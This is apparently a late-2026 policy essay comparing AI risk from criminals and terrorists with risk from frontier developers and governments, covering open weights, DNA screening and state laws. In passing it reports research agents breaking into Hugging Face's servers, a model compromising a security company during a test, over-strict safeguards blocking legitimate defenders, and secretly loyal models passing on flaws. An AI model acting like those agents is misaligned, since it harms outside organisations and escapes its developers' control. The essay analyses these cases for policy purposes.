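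Congress could extend the rule to everyone. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen its orders, and would have testers try to get dangerous orders past the screening, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In the House, a bipartisan bill has been with the Energy and Commerce Committee since August 31 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and NTI is already urging the next Congress to pass a combined version.

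An American law would still not directly cover most of the world's suppliers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own policies. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, think American rules could also spread abroad, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to screen too.

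## Which source of risk is larger?

Small actors account for far more reported cases of AI harm than frontier developers and governments do. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* covers 1,600 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. It finds that malicious actors account for more of them than any other category, and that most of those cases involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. TechRound reports that 132 of 346 incidents in 2025 involved fraud. In one case in the database, a British widow lost £500,000 in a romance scam that used AI to impersonate the actor Jason Momoa.

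### What incident counts leave out

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) come closest to a breakdown by actor in *Whose Risks Count?* They combined three databases, including the OECD's incident monitor, and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. They then identified the organisations that had supplied or used the AI system in each case. At least one was a company registered with the SEC, the American financial regulator, in 2,230 cases, and none was in the other 6,771.

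The figures don't show that big companies cause a quarter of the harm. OpenAI isn't registered with the SEC, but it is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. The 2,230 cases also include crimes by outsiders. For example, if scammers run deepfake advertisements on Facebook, the case counts towards Meta's total.

Most harm from AI probably never reaches an incident database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six obstacles: someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, then the database must pick up the report, and its editors must decide it fits their definition. If half the remaining harms passed each stage, one in 64 would get in. The count also depends on where editors look. The AI Incident Database's editors recently searched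 Balkan news sources for cases they had missed (AI Incident Database, 2026).

The databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking victim. They are least likely to record slow harm spread across many people, so a government that gradually increases surveillance of its citizens may never appear in them. But they also miss a lot of crime, because attackers don't announce themselves and few people report failed attacks. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell from the data whether AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams were getting worse.

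Developers' accidents are also easy to miss. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have the fullest records of their own failures but little incentive to share them. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%. Only 2% of the incidents in the MIT tracker happened before release, the stage at which OpenAI's research model attacked Hugging Face. The AI Incident Database does list some similar cases, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 reportedly published a malicious software package during a test and compromised a real security company.

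Counting incidents also ignores the size of the harm. Allmendinger and colleagues treat an ongoing episode as one incident, so Xinjiang's whole surveillance system would count once, the same as the widow's romance scam. Only 40 of their 1,901 cases concerned the concentration of power. The records are good evidence that criminals already do a lot of harm with AI, but they are nearly useless for comparing disasters that haven't happened yet.

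### How informed people rank the risks

In January 2026, Amodei listed the large actors he feared most, in order of severity. He put the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines strong AI, autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI came second. They have safeguards against turning soldiers and spies on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that leaders might get around those safeguards. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres came third because their governments could seize the centres. AI companies came fourth. They have the models, the expertise and huge numbers of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

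Amodei considers the objection that nuclear weapons would deter any country from conquering others with AI. He replies that AI might find ways to disable the deterrent, or that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment to retaliate. He also thinks a balance of power between countries would do little to stop governments from repressing their own people.

In July, critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei denied this in a statement published by Anthropic and again ranked his fears about AI. He worried most that authoritarian governments would build better AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or impose extreme repression. He put cyberattacks, biological attacks and serious misalignment together in second place. His ranking is therefore much stronger support for the claim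 that governments are the largest danger than for the claim that frontier developers are.

Amodei has a commercial interest in his ranking. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation that he recommends. Ranking AI companies fourth also suits him, and he admits that it is awkward for the head of one to judge them. Ranking democracies second served his interests less well, because the American government was his customer. The order also depends on where a person lives. By Amodei's own account, the people most likely to suffer from the Chinese Communist Party's use of AI are Chinese, so someone in Xinjiang could reasonably rank the same actors differently from someone in Ohio.

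In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin ranks war as the biggest threat. Countries at war have often used new technology for mass destruction, and he sees clear ways for AI to make war more likely, such as undermining nuclear deterrence or raising a false alarm. He thinks permanent totalitarian rule would be terrible but is unlikely, because totalitarian states have been rare and he has seen no good evidence that AI would favour them. Amodei disagrees with him on this. Martin also thinks widespread terrorism with AI-designed weapons might be as dangerous as war, so his ranking partly supports both sides.

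Martin wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent extreme suffering in the long run and has no AI products to sell. But his evidence is thin. He says he scored the scenarios by intuition, and he drew on a 2019 survey whose respondents typically rated their confidence at 2 out of 7. He also imagined a world ten to twenty years away and deliberately left out AI takeover. His most useful point is that governments could cause a catastrophe with AI by fighting each other, even without a coup.

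For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable, such as lasting authoritarian rule. On average, they gave similar chances to weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%, 95% confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5) and concentration of power (18.0%, 12.1 to 24.8).

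Even if weapons and cyberattacks had clearly ranked first, that wouldn't have settled the dispute, because the category ranges from national autonomous-weapons programmes to lone attackers with off-the-shelf tools. The survey may also understate how bad a concentration of power could be. Saeri and colleagues concede that irreversible authoritarian rule might deserve the same severity rating as 100 million deaths, rather than one million.

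The experts largely agreed that developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, including governments and regulators, were the most responsible for addressing the risks. This does not rank the actors by how dangerous they are, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility to include the duty and the ability to prevent harm. A company could therefore score highly because of crimes that other people commit with its models.

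The percentages are probably too high. Specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters, and people who agree to a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Many of them also work on AI risk for a living. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the analysis.

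### Could releasing dangerous weights save lives?

Ryan Greenblatt's ranking leads him to argue, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, that the benefits of releasing the weights of models that help amateurs make bioweapons probably outweigh the roughly 100,000 expected deaths a year. Outside researchers could use the weights to study how to keep AI under control, and the public would learn what AI can do. Both might make an AI takeover less likely, and public awareness might also help prevent a coup. He doesn't campaign for such releases, which he calls "a large tax in blood", but he thinks people who mainly fear a takeover shouldn't campaign against them either.

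On his figures, five years of releasing open weights would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the 1.6 billion expected deaths from takeover and other causes by just one part in 3,200. Even if that total were a hundred times too high, a reduction of about 3% would be enough.

By the same arithmetic, if release made a takeover even slightly more likely, for instance by helping more people advance AI, the extra deaths could far exceed those from bioterrorism. Greenblatt accepts that release would have some such effects, but guesses that its good effects are larger. His argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether release raises or lowers the risk of takeover, and hardly at all on how many people might die in pandemics.

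His pandemic estimate may be too high in any case. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by individuals and very small groups. It estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped to plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year. The median estimates of the paper's eleven reviewers imply about half that increase.

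The epidemics Righetti considers are more likely than Greenblatt's but much less deadly. He assumes that one would typically kill about 2.5 million people, less than a tenth of the COVID death toll that Greenblatt uses. Neither figure is precise. With such AI available, Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, which includes Greenblatt's estimate.

AI may not help novices much soon. The forecasters questioned by Parry and colleagues expected 11% of novices with AI to finish the core laboratory tasks if someone repeated Active Site's trial in 2030, compared with 5.2% in 2025. But forecasters have underestimated AI before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants predicted that AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after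 2030, but within months researchers found that OpenAI's o3 already could.

The benefit of open weights to safety research is harder to measure. One reader of Greenblatt's post objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, which are less likely to help a terrorist. Open weights do help researchers, since Lamerton and Roger used them to study secret loyalties. But that doesn't show that researchers need the weights of the most capable models, or that everyone else should have them. Greenblatt himself says the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

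Greenblatt's conclusion may also soon stop holding. He expects open release to become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can spread and survive on their own. METR thought Anthropic's models of July 2026 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so if that threshold is close to Greenblatt's, he might have to oppose some open releases from early 2027.

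### A worked comparison

This section compares the harm that might begin in the five years to the end of 2031. Most of the numbers here are invented and are useful only for finding which assumptions determine the ranking.

- **Small actors.** AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to the chance of a deliberate epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. Over five years, that is 62,500 expected deaths. Both numbers come from Righetti's study, the first from his reviewers' estimates, and they assume that AI becomes as helpful to attackers as he supposed.
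- **Accidents.** There is a 0.1% chance over the five years that a developer's model causes an accident that kills 10 million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths.
- **Seizure of power.** There is a 1% chance over the five years that a leader uses AI to impose a dictatorship on a democracy of 300 million people, killing one million. That is another 10,000 expected deaths.

Counting only deaths, small actors are about three times as dangerous as large ones. To include lost liberty, we can measure both harms in years of life. Suppose that each death means a loss of 40 years, and that living under the dictatorship for a year is as bad as losing a tenth of a year. Small actors then cause a loss of 2.5 million years. Large actors cause a loss of 0.8 million years through deaths, plus 0.3 million for each year the dictatorship lasts.

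How long the dictatorship lasts depends on the country's chance of regaining its freedom each year. It lasts two years on average if that chance is 50%, and 20 years if it is 5%. The table gives the expected loss in millions of years of life.

| Assumptions | Small actors | Large actors |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Liberty counts, 50% yearly chance of recovery | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Liberty counts, 5% yearly chance of recovery | 2.5 | 6.8 |
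| Same, but a year of dictatorship costs only one week | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Liberty counts in full, 5% chance of recovery, only harm that begins in 2027 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Deaths only, plus a 1-in-10,000 chance that AI kills everyone | 2.5 | 32.8 |

Large actors become the larger source of risk if the dictatorship lasts a little under six years. That is a modest requirement, since Franco ruled Spain for 36 years. Amodei fears that AI would make such regimes even harder to overthrow. But someone who thinks a year under dictatorship is only as bad as losing a week of life would consider small actors the larger risk even if the regime lasted 20 years.

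Small actors also account for a larger share of the risk over a shorter horizon, because criminals can use today's models straight away. In the row for 2027, the assumed chance of a seizure of power that year is only 0.02%, because AI can't yet replace an army. The assumed chance of the accident is 0.01%, because developers' models have less control over vital systems than they may have later.

The last row shows that a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh everything else. An equal chance that a terrorist causes extinction with mirror life would cancel it out. Nobody knows either probability to within a factor of ten, so ranking the risks by expected deaths is mostly a guess about which group is more likely to cause extinction.

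The 1% chance of a seizure of power is the weakest of the table's other numbers. If a seizure's probability were below about a third of 1%, small actors would again be the larger source of risk, assuming liberty is counted in full and the yearly chance of recovery is 5%. But the epidemic figure is generous to the small-actor case, because it is an increase of 0.5 percentage points a year, while Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the whole risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including laboratory accidents, at 0.2%. The example also leaves out war, ordinary fraud and the repression that states already practise.

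Small actors look more dangerous than large ones over the next year, but the reverse seems true over five years if we give lasting dictatorship much weight. The five-year judgement is less certain because it depends on a kind of event that has never happened.

### Does the division hold?

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the usual distinction between misuse and misalignment. As models become agents, people will misuse them by giving them harmful tasks to carry out on their own. Once the task is given, what happens may look much the same as if the model had decided to act by itself. Many defences also work in both cases. Searching for a trigger that someone hid in a model, for example, is much like checking whether a model will turn on its users of its own accord.

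Ngo would instead talk about a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. He argues that most of the time we don't need to know who is in charge of it. The term fits a coup with secretly loyal models well, because the plotter might not know whether he or the AI was in control. It doesn't fit the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents were trying to pass a test and no person was directing the attack. Who is in charge also matters for deterrence, because the threat of prison may stop a general but probably won't stop a model.

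Ngo distinguishes the fear of small coalitions, which leads people to worry that AI will spread too widely, from the fear of large ones, which leads them to worry that too few people will control it. His example of bioweapons shows that the case for open weights can depend on which actors are the threat. If terrorists are the danger, open weights look reckless. But military programmes have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, and a state with such a programme would have AI whether or not anyone published weights, so open models might mainly help everyone else defend themselves. Martin thinks that states generally have little interest in bioweapons because these weapons are of limited use in battle. If he is right, the risk from terrorists should count for more.

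The line between large and small actors blurs when models change hands. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei quotes a 2025 speech in which Vice President JD Vance said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. A state that steals a model's weights can have a frontier model even if it couldn't train one. Open weights could help such a state without theft. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that North Korea probably couldn't build a frontier model but might be able to fine-tune one for dangerous uses.

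Models can also pass from large actors to small ones. Amodei says an authoritarian state backs the companies that distil American models on an industrial scale, and that many of these companies publish their weights. The evidence that Beijing directs the releases is weak. A gang using one of these models to hack a hospital would still be diffuse misuse. But either the American developer or the Chinese company might have prevented many such attacks at once, whereas the police have to catch one gang at a time.

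Amodei's main fear is that the most dangerous model might be one that its makers train in secret and give only to China's army and security ministry. No rule about public releases would affect such a model, so this fear doesn't depend on whether weights are open.

The division between large and small actors is still useful for saying who did something, but the risks from the two groups aren't independent. A state that stole a frontier model could use it to repress its own people, and if the weights then leaked, criminals could use them too. Better security at the developer would reduce both risks, so the case for it doesn't depend on which is larger.

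## Does restricting open-weight models concentrate power?

Better security at AI companies would reduce the risks from both large and small actors, but many other safety measures reduce one and increase the other. For example, restricting access to a capable model means fewer criminals can use it, but it also gives the people who still have access an advantage over everyone else.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes a choice between control and distribution. Control includes limits on open weights and on who may use frontier models. Distribution means spreading AI widely and more openness about how companies and governments use it internally. Barak doubts that either extreme would end well. He accepts narrow restrictions that address a specific, measurable risk. But he wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong models, because legislatures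 and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the officials they are supposed to check.

### How much power do open weights spread?

Open weights are most useful for avoiding dependence on a supplier. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours of the government's letter in June, but neither a government nor a developer can remotely switch off a model that a company runs on its own machines.

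Open weights would do less to stop a small group with exclusive access to the best AI. Ben_N (2026), in *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, doubts that publishing weights would spread power much if only a few organisations could afford to run models on a large scale. OpenAI's computing capacity supports this view. At the end of 2025 it was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, enough to hold more than 90,000 compressed copies of Kimi K3 at about 18 chips each. OpenAI's internal models would probably also be months ahead of anything the public could download.

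The supply of open models also depends on a few powerful backers. The strongest open models come from China, and Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its best AI. In the United States, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, championed open models until he resigned on November 12, as Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reported. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) summarises a Financial Times article suggesting that his departure could weaken open models and help developers of closed ones. People can keep models they have already downloaded, but those models will soon be out of date if nobody funds new ones.

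Restricting open weights would therefore concentrate power mainly by making businesses, researchers and smaller countries more dependent on a few suppliers. It would make less difference to the lead those suppliers already have.

### The July 2026 dispute

The launch of Kimi K3 on July 16 revived talk in Washington of banning Chinese models. In 2025, officials had considered several ways of doing this, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). One was to put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to deal with them. Another was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who opposed regulation blocked these plans, but some of them had since left, and the Chinese models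 had become much better.

The administration then accused K3's developer, Moonshot, of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended open models and ordinary distillation but called covert, industrial-scale copying unacceptable. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, blamed the leading closed developers, saying they wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

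The industry letter followed on July 24, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 200 companies and organisations that signed it. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models are also risky, because hackers can break into them, they can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and each becomes a single point of failure if everyone relies on only a few. They say open models let more people look for flaws and build safeguards, help customers avoid being locked in to one supplier, and give defenders access to tools as good as the attackers'. The signatories asked the government to help researchers and start-ups get computing power and to avoid early restrictions on open models.

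Three days later came Amodei's reply, the Anthropic statement in which he denied wanting a ban. He described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop an authoritarian government from building better AI, and would do little about terrorists, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

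1. Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling. This would limit what Chinese developers can train.
2. Crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which partly makes up for a shortage of chips.
3. Require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Amodei wants this to apply worldwide, so China would have to agree. He thinks it might, since it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

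The first two measures would also concentrate power, because they would keep the best AI in fewer countries.

The third could be much harder on open models than on closed ones, even though it sounds neutral. Testing does little good if developers can release models that fail, and MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that safety reviews must come with a ban on such models. The developer of a closed model that failed could add filters and monitor its users. The developer of an open model would have no equally reliable fix, because people who download the model can remove the filters. A rule that treated both kinds alike might therefore prevent the release of the strongest open models while similar closed ones stayed on sale.

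In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander notes this ambiguity in Amodei's statement and points out that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Amodei's praise might not apply to them for long. Amodei answers that tests should decide whether open models are riskier, and that new training methods might make them safer. With current safeguards, his position could amount to a ban on the most capable open models, though it isn't a ban on open weights in general.

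The US government has so far placed few restrictions on open models. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House's unpublished framework for cooperating with developers before they release models explicitly did not restrict open models after release. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation.

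In November the House Homeland Security Committee compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei equipment that American phone companies installed and Congress later had to pay to remove. It found that no American open model could compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance, and its first group of recommendations is about building one that can. A ban imposed before there was a good American open model would push many customers towards OpenAI and Anthropic.

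### Who gains from each position

Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when more organisations train and run models. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia also benefits if the work is spread among many developers, because none of them will be strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face makes its money from a platform for sharing models and data.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones could force it to lower its prices. It was also preparing to go public, after reaching a valuation of $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

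Business models don't fully explain who signed the letter, however. OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models, yet both signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* nevertheless describes the industry as dividing along economic lines. OpenAI and Google probably gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing weights.

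The evidence of private lobbying for a ban is thin. One anonymous source told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. The companies on both sides have so much money at stake that their support for a policy is weak evidence that it is a good one.

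### Do open models help defenders?

The best evidence that restricting open-weight models concentrates power comes from Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July, the company had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. It first tried leading closed models, which Fortune (2026) later reported were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The work involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked it because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

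Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the stolen passwords and keys in the log never left the company. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The programmer Simon Willison thinks the incident is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting defenders.

The agents ran on OpenAI's own models, so a ban on open weights would have taken away the defenders' tool without affecting the attackers. But the case supports a weaker conclusion than the letter's. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier, which suggests defenders need good models they can run themselves, though not necessarily the best ones. A closed developer could also have solved part of the problem by approving Hugging Face's security team in advance, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its passwords to an outsider.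 Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

Biology is a harder case for supporters of open weights. The letter's argument about defenders mentions only cybersecurity, where a hospital can use the same model as a hacker to find and fix flaws in its software. Access to the model wouldn't let the hospital vaccinate a city quickly. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending a population takes years even if everything goes well. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID vaccines.

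Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because cheap AI agents could install fixes and watch for intruders at organisations that can't afford security staff. He therefore cares at least as much about getting AI to defenders as about keeping it from attackers. He is less sure about biology, where he thinks a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions mainly gives people time to build other defences. So the letter's claim seems reasonable for cybersecurity, at least in the long run, but it is a poor basis for releasing a model that can guide someone through making a pandemic virus.

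### Waiting for a warning

Alexander expects a smaller disaster to come before a huge one, so he is neutral about open weights and thinks people worried about AI safety should not use their political influence to seek a ban now. He thinks the public hates paying to prepare for a disaster but happily overreacts once one has begun. In his view, campaigners should therefore push for action in advance only if waiting for the first warning would be too late, as he thinks it would be with an AI takeover. With hacking, he expects that criminals would do billions of dollars of damage and the government would step in long before society collapsed.

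He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. The median death toll in the attacks he looked at was zero, and AI would presumably make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. He expects the government would panic and ban everything if an AI-assisted attack killed even two people.

This could fail if nobody attempts a small attack in time. Suppose AI took three years to go from doubling an attack's deadliness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of at least one serious attempt in that period would be about 95% if there were one a year on average, but about 26% if there were one a decade. Alexander answers that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would probably get the government's attention.

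A ban after the first attack would also leave the published models in circulation. An attack might take months to prepare, and developers could publish much better and more dangerous models in the meantime. Investigators might not be able to tell which model the attackers had used, if any. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that the models are safe.

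The overreaction that Alexander expects is itself a danger, and a similar panic starts the arms race in Barak's "hot mess" example. Even people who want to wait could agree now on a narrow rule for the government to adopt after a first attack, so that it has a better option than a general ban.

### Should some abilities never spread?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should concentrate on making society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. They proposed this in *AI as Normal Technology* and defend it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, both from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous abilities from spreading, mainly because it relies on a single barrier. Governments can control nuclear weapons to some extent because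 enriched uranium is hard to make, but the main techniques for building AI are well known, and rivals catch up within months.

To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer, a government would have to restrict open weights and then ordinary access to closed models. It might eventually have to decide what researchers could publish. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with the US government's attempts to limit encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Officials and courts later lifted many of these limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan would prefer to fund security testing at schools, hospitals and power companies, reward people who report flaws, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

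Their best precedent is software that automatically searches programs for flaws. It has been better than people at finding them for years, and anyone can download it, yet it became mainly a defensive tool. They don't claim such changes are painless. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

The opposing view is that a few abilities are too dangerous to spread at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis is that some future technology might make mass destruction so easy that civilisation could not survive without far more policing than it has now. If attacks became cheap, fast and hard to detect, resilience might not be enough, because even a few successful ones could be too many. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, makes a milder argument. He thinks AI, whose abilities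 surprise even its developers, is abnormal enough to justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Permanent limits would concentrate power, perhaps more than anything else discussed here. As training became cheaper, the government would have to watch more people to enforce the limits, and it would presumably have the AI that everyone else was forbidden to use. Ben_N thinks mass surveillance might be the only answer to such a technology in the distant future, but considers it very unlikely to be necessary for the threats of the next few years. He would first control materials and equipment to guard against bioterrorism, and restrict access to models only as a last resort. He makes a partial exception for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

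Kapoor and Narayanan are right that delay is worth little unless somebody uses the time. But they also admit that the American government is bad at the kind of work they recommend, which needs money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies. The delays and gaps in DNA screening policy are an example. Giving an order to a few companies is much easier. Until better defences exist, a few months' delay in releasing a model with dangerous biological abilities could be very valuable.

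### Staged release and vetted access

Developers can also give a model to some people before others. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it held back its GPT-2 language model because it feared a flood of fake news and spam, according to Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026). The most important recent case is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page report on the model, so outsiders could at least read about it. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was planning a similar release through its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

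Glasswing probably did a lot of good, but it left Anthropic to choose who got a head start. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that the reaction to Mythos could leave power over AI in fewer hands. In *Cut Off*, Leicht is concerned about middle powers, which had planned to get by with models that were merely good enough. Such plans assume that these countries' defenders will get important abilities before attackers do, but Glasswing showed that a company in San Francisco might decide not to give them early access.

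Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) suggests widening oversight without widely releasing the model. Independent auditors would examine it, the company would have to publish overall performance figures, and academic and civil-society researchers would get funded access. These measures would help outsiders learn what the model can do, but they wouldn't help a small hospital that needed to use it, so vetted access also has to reach ordinary defenders.

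The most detailed proposal for open weights is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and the safety organisation Concordia AI. It sorts models into three zones. Under the framework, developers may publish the weights of a green model, should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and should not release a red one. They must judge a model by the worst that a well-resourced group could make it do after removing its safeguards. An open model therefore reaches the yellow or red zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

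The limits also depend on how well society can defend itself. Tse and colleagues would tolerate a more capable open model if DNA screening were good and software well maintained. This is sensible because restrictions can then end when defences improve. It also makes Kapoor and Narayanan's programme useful in practice, since each improvement in resilience makes more openness safe.

The proposal's main weakness is that developers would largely judge their own models. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 showed that staging also has limits. Private testing can give defenders a short time to prepare, but it can't make a dangerous model safe to publish.

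Any limit on open weights may also be hard to enforce, since copies can spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy replies that a ban could still apply to sites such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. That would be a significant obstacle to using the largest models, but a much smaller one for models that fit on a laptop. It also wouldn't stop people who used services abroad.

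### The gap between internal and public models

Delaying public release can make a developer more powerful if it keeps using the model itself. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Lifland (2026) points out that Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos internally on February 24 and still had not released the model publicly four months later. He thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

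Lifland worries that the most dangerous stage comes before release, when a model may be building its successor. A misaligned or secretly loyal model could pass on its flaw while the public was still waiting for safety tests to finish. Outsiders would then have less warning and weaker AI to respond with. He therefore tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

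He accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that earlier release would help rivals do their own AI research or distil the model. He guesses that the benefits of release are still larger, but he is far from confident.

His argument supports public access but not necessarily open weights. In June, for example, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. People could see much of what the new system could do, and Anthropic could still withdraw it. But Hugging Face found a month later that the safeguards that make such a release possible can also block honest defenders.

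Barak makes a related argument about models that developers consider too risky for the public. If a developer trusts such a model to train its successor or work for the military, which are among the most sensitive jobs an AI can do, he thinks it should be able to build good enough safeguards for everyone else. He overstates this a little, because a model inside a company doesn't face millions of strangers, some of whom want to misuse it. But failures inside a company are also easier to miss, as OpenAI's were in July. If a model is too dangerous to release because its developer can't control what it does, the developer has a strong reason to stop using it internally too. That would set the developer back much more than delaying the public release, which may be why Anthropic only delayed the release of Mythos.

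## Which rules would bind developers and governments?

Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that applied only to releases would not have covered them. If the main danger comes from the organisations that build AI, the law has to cover what they do with their models before release. It also has to restrain governments, which is harder because governments make and enforce the laws. Officials with the power to stop a dangerous model can also use that power against a company they dislike.

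### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are among the laws in force in early December 2026 that put special duties on frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

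| Law | In force | Duty about internal use | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Send the state risk summaries, usually every three months | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
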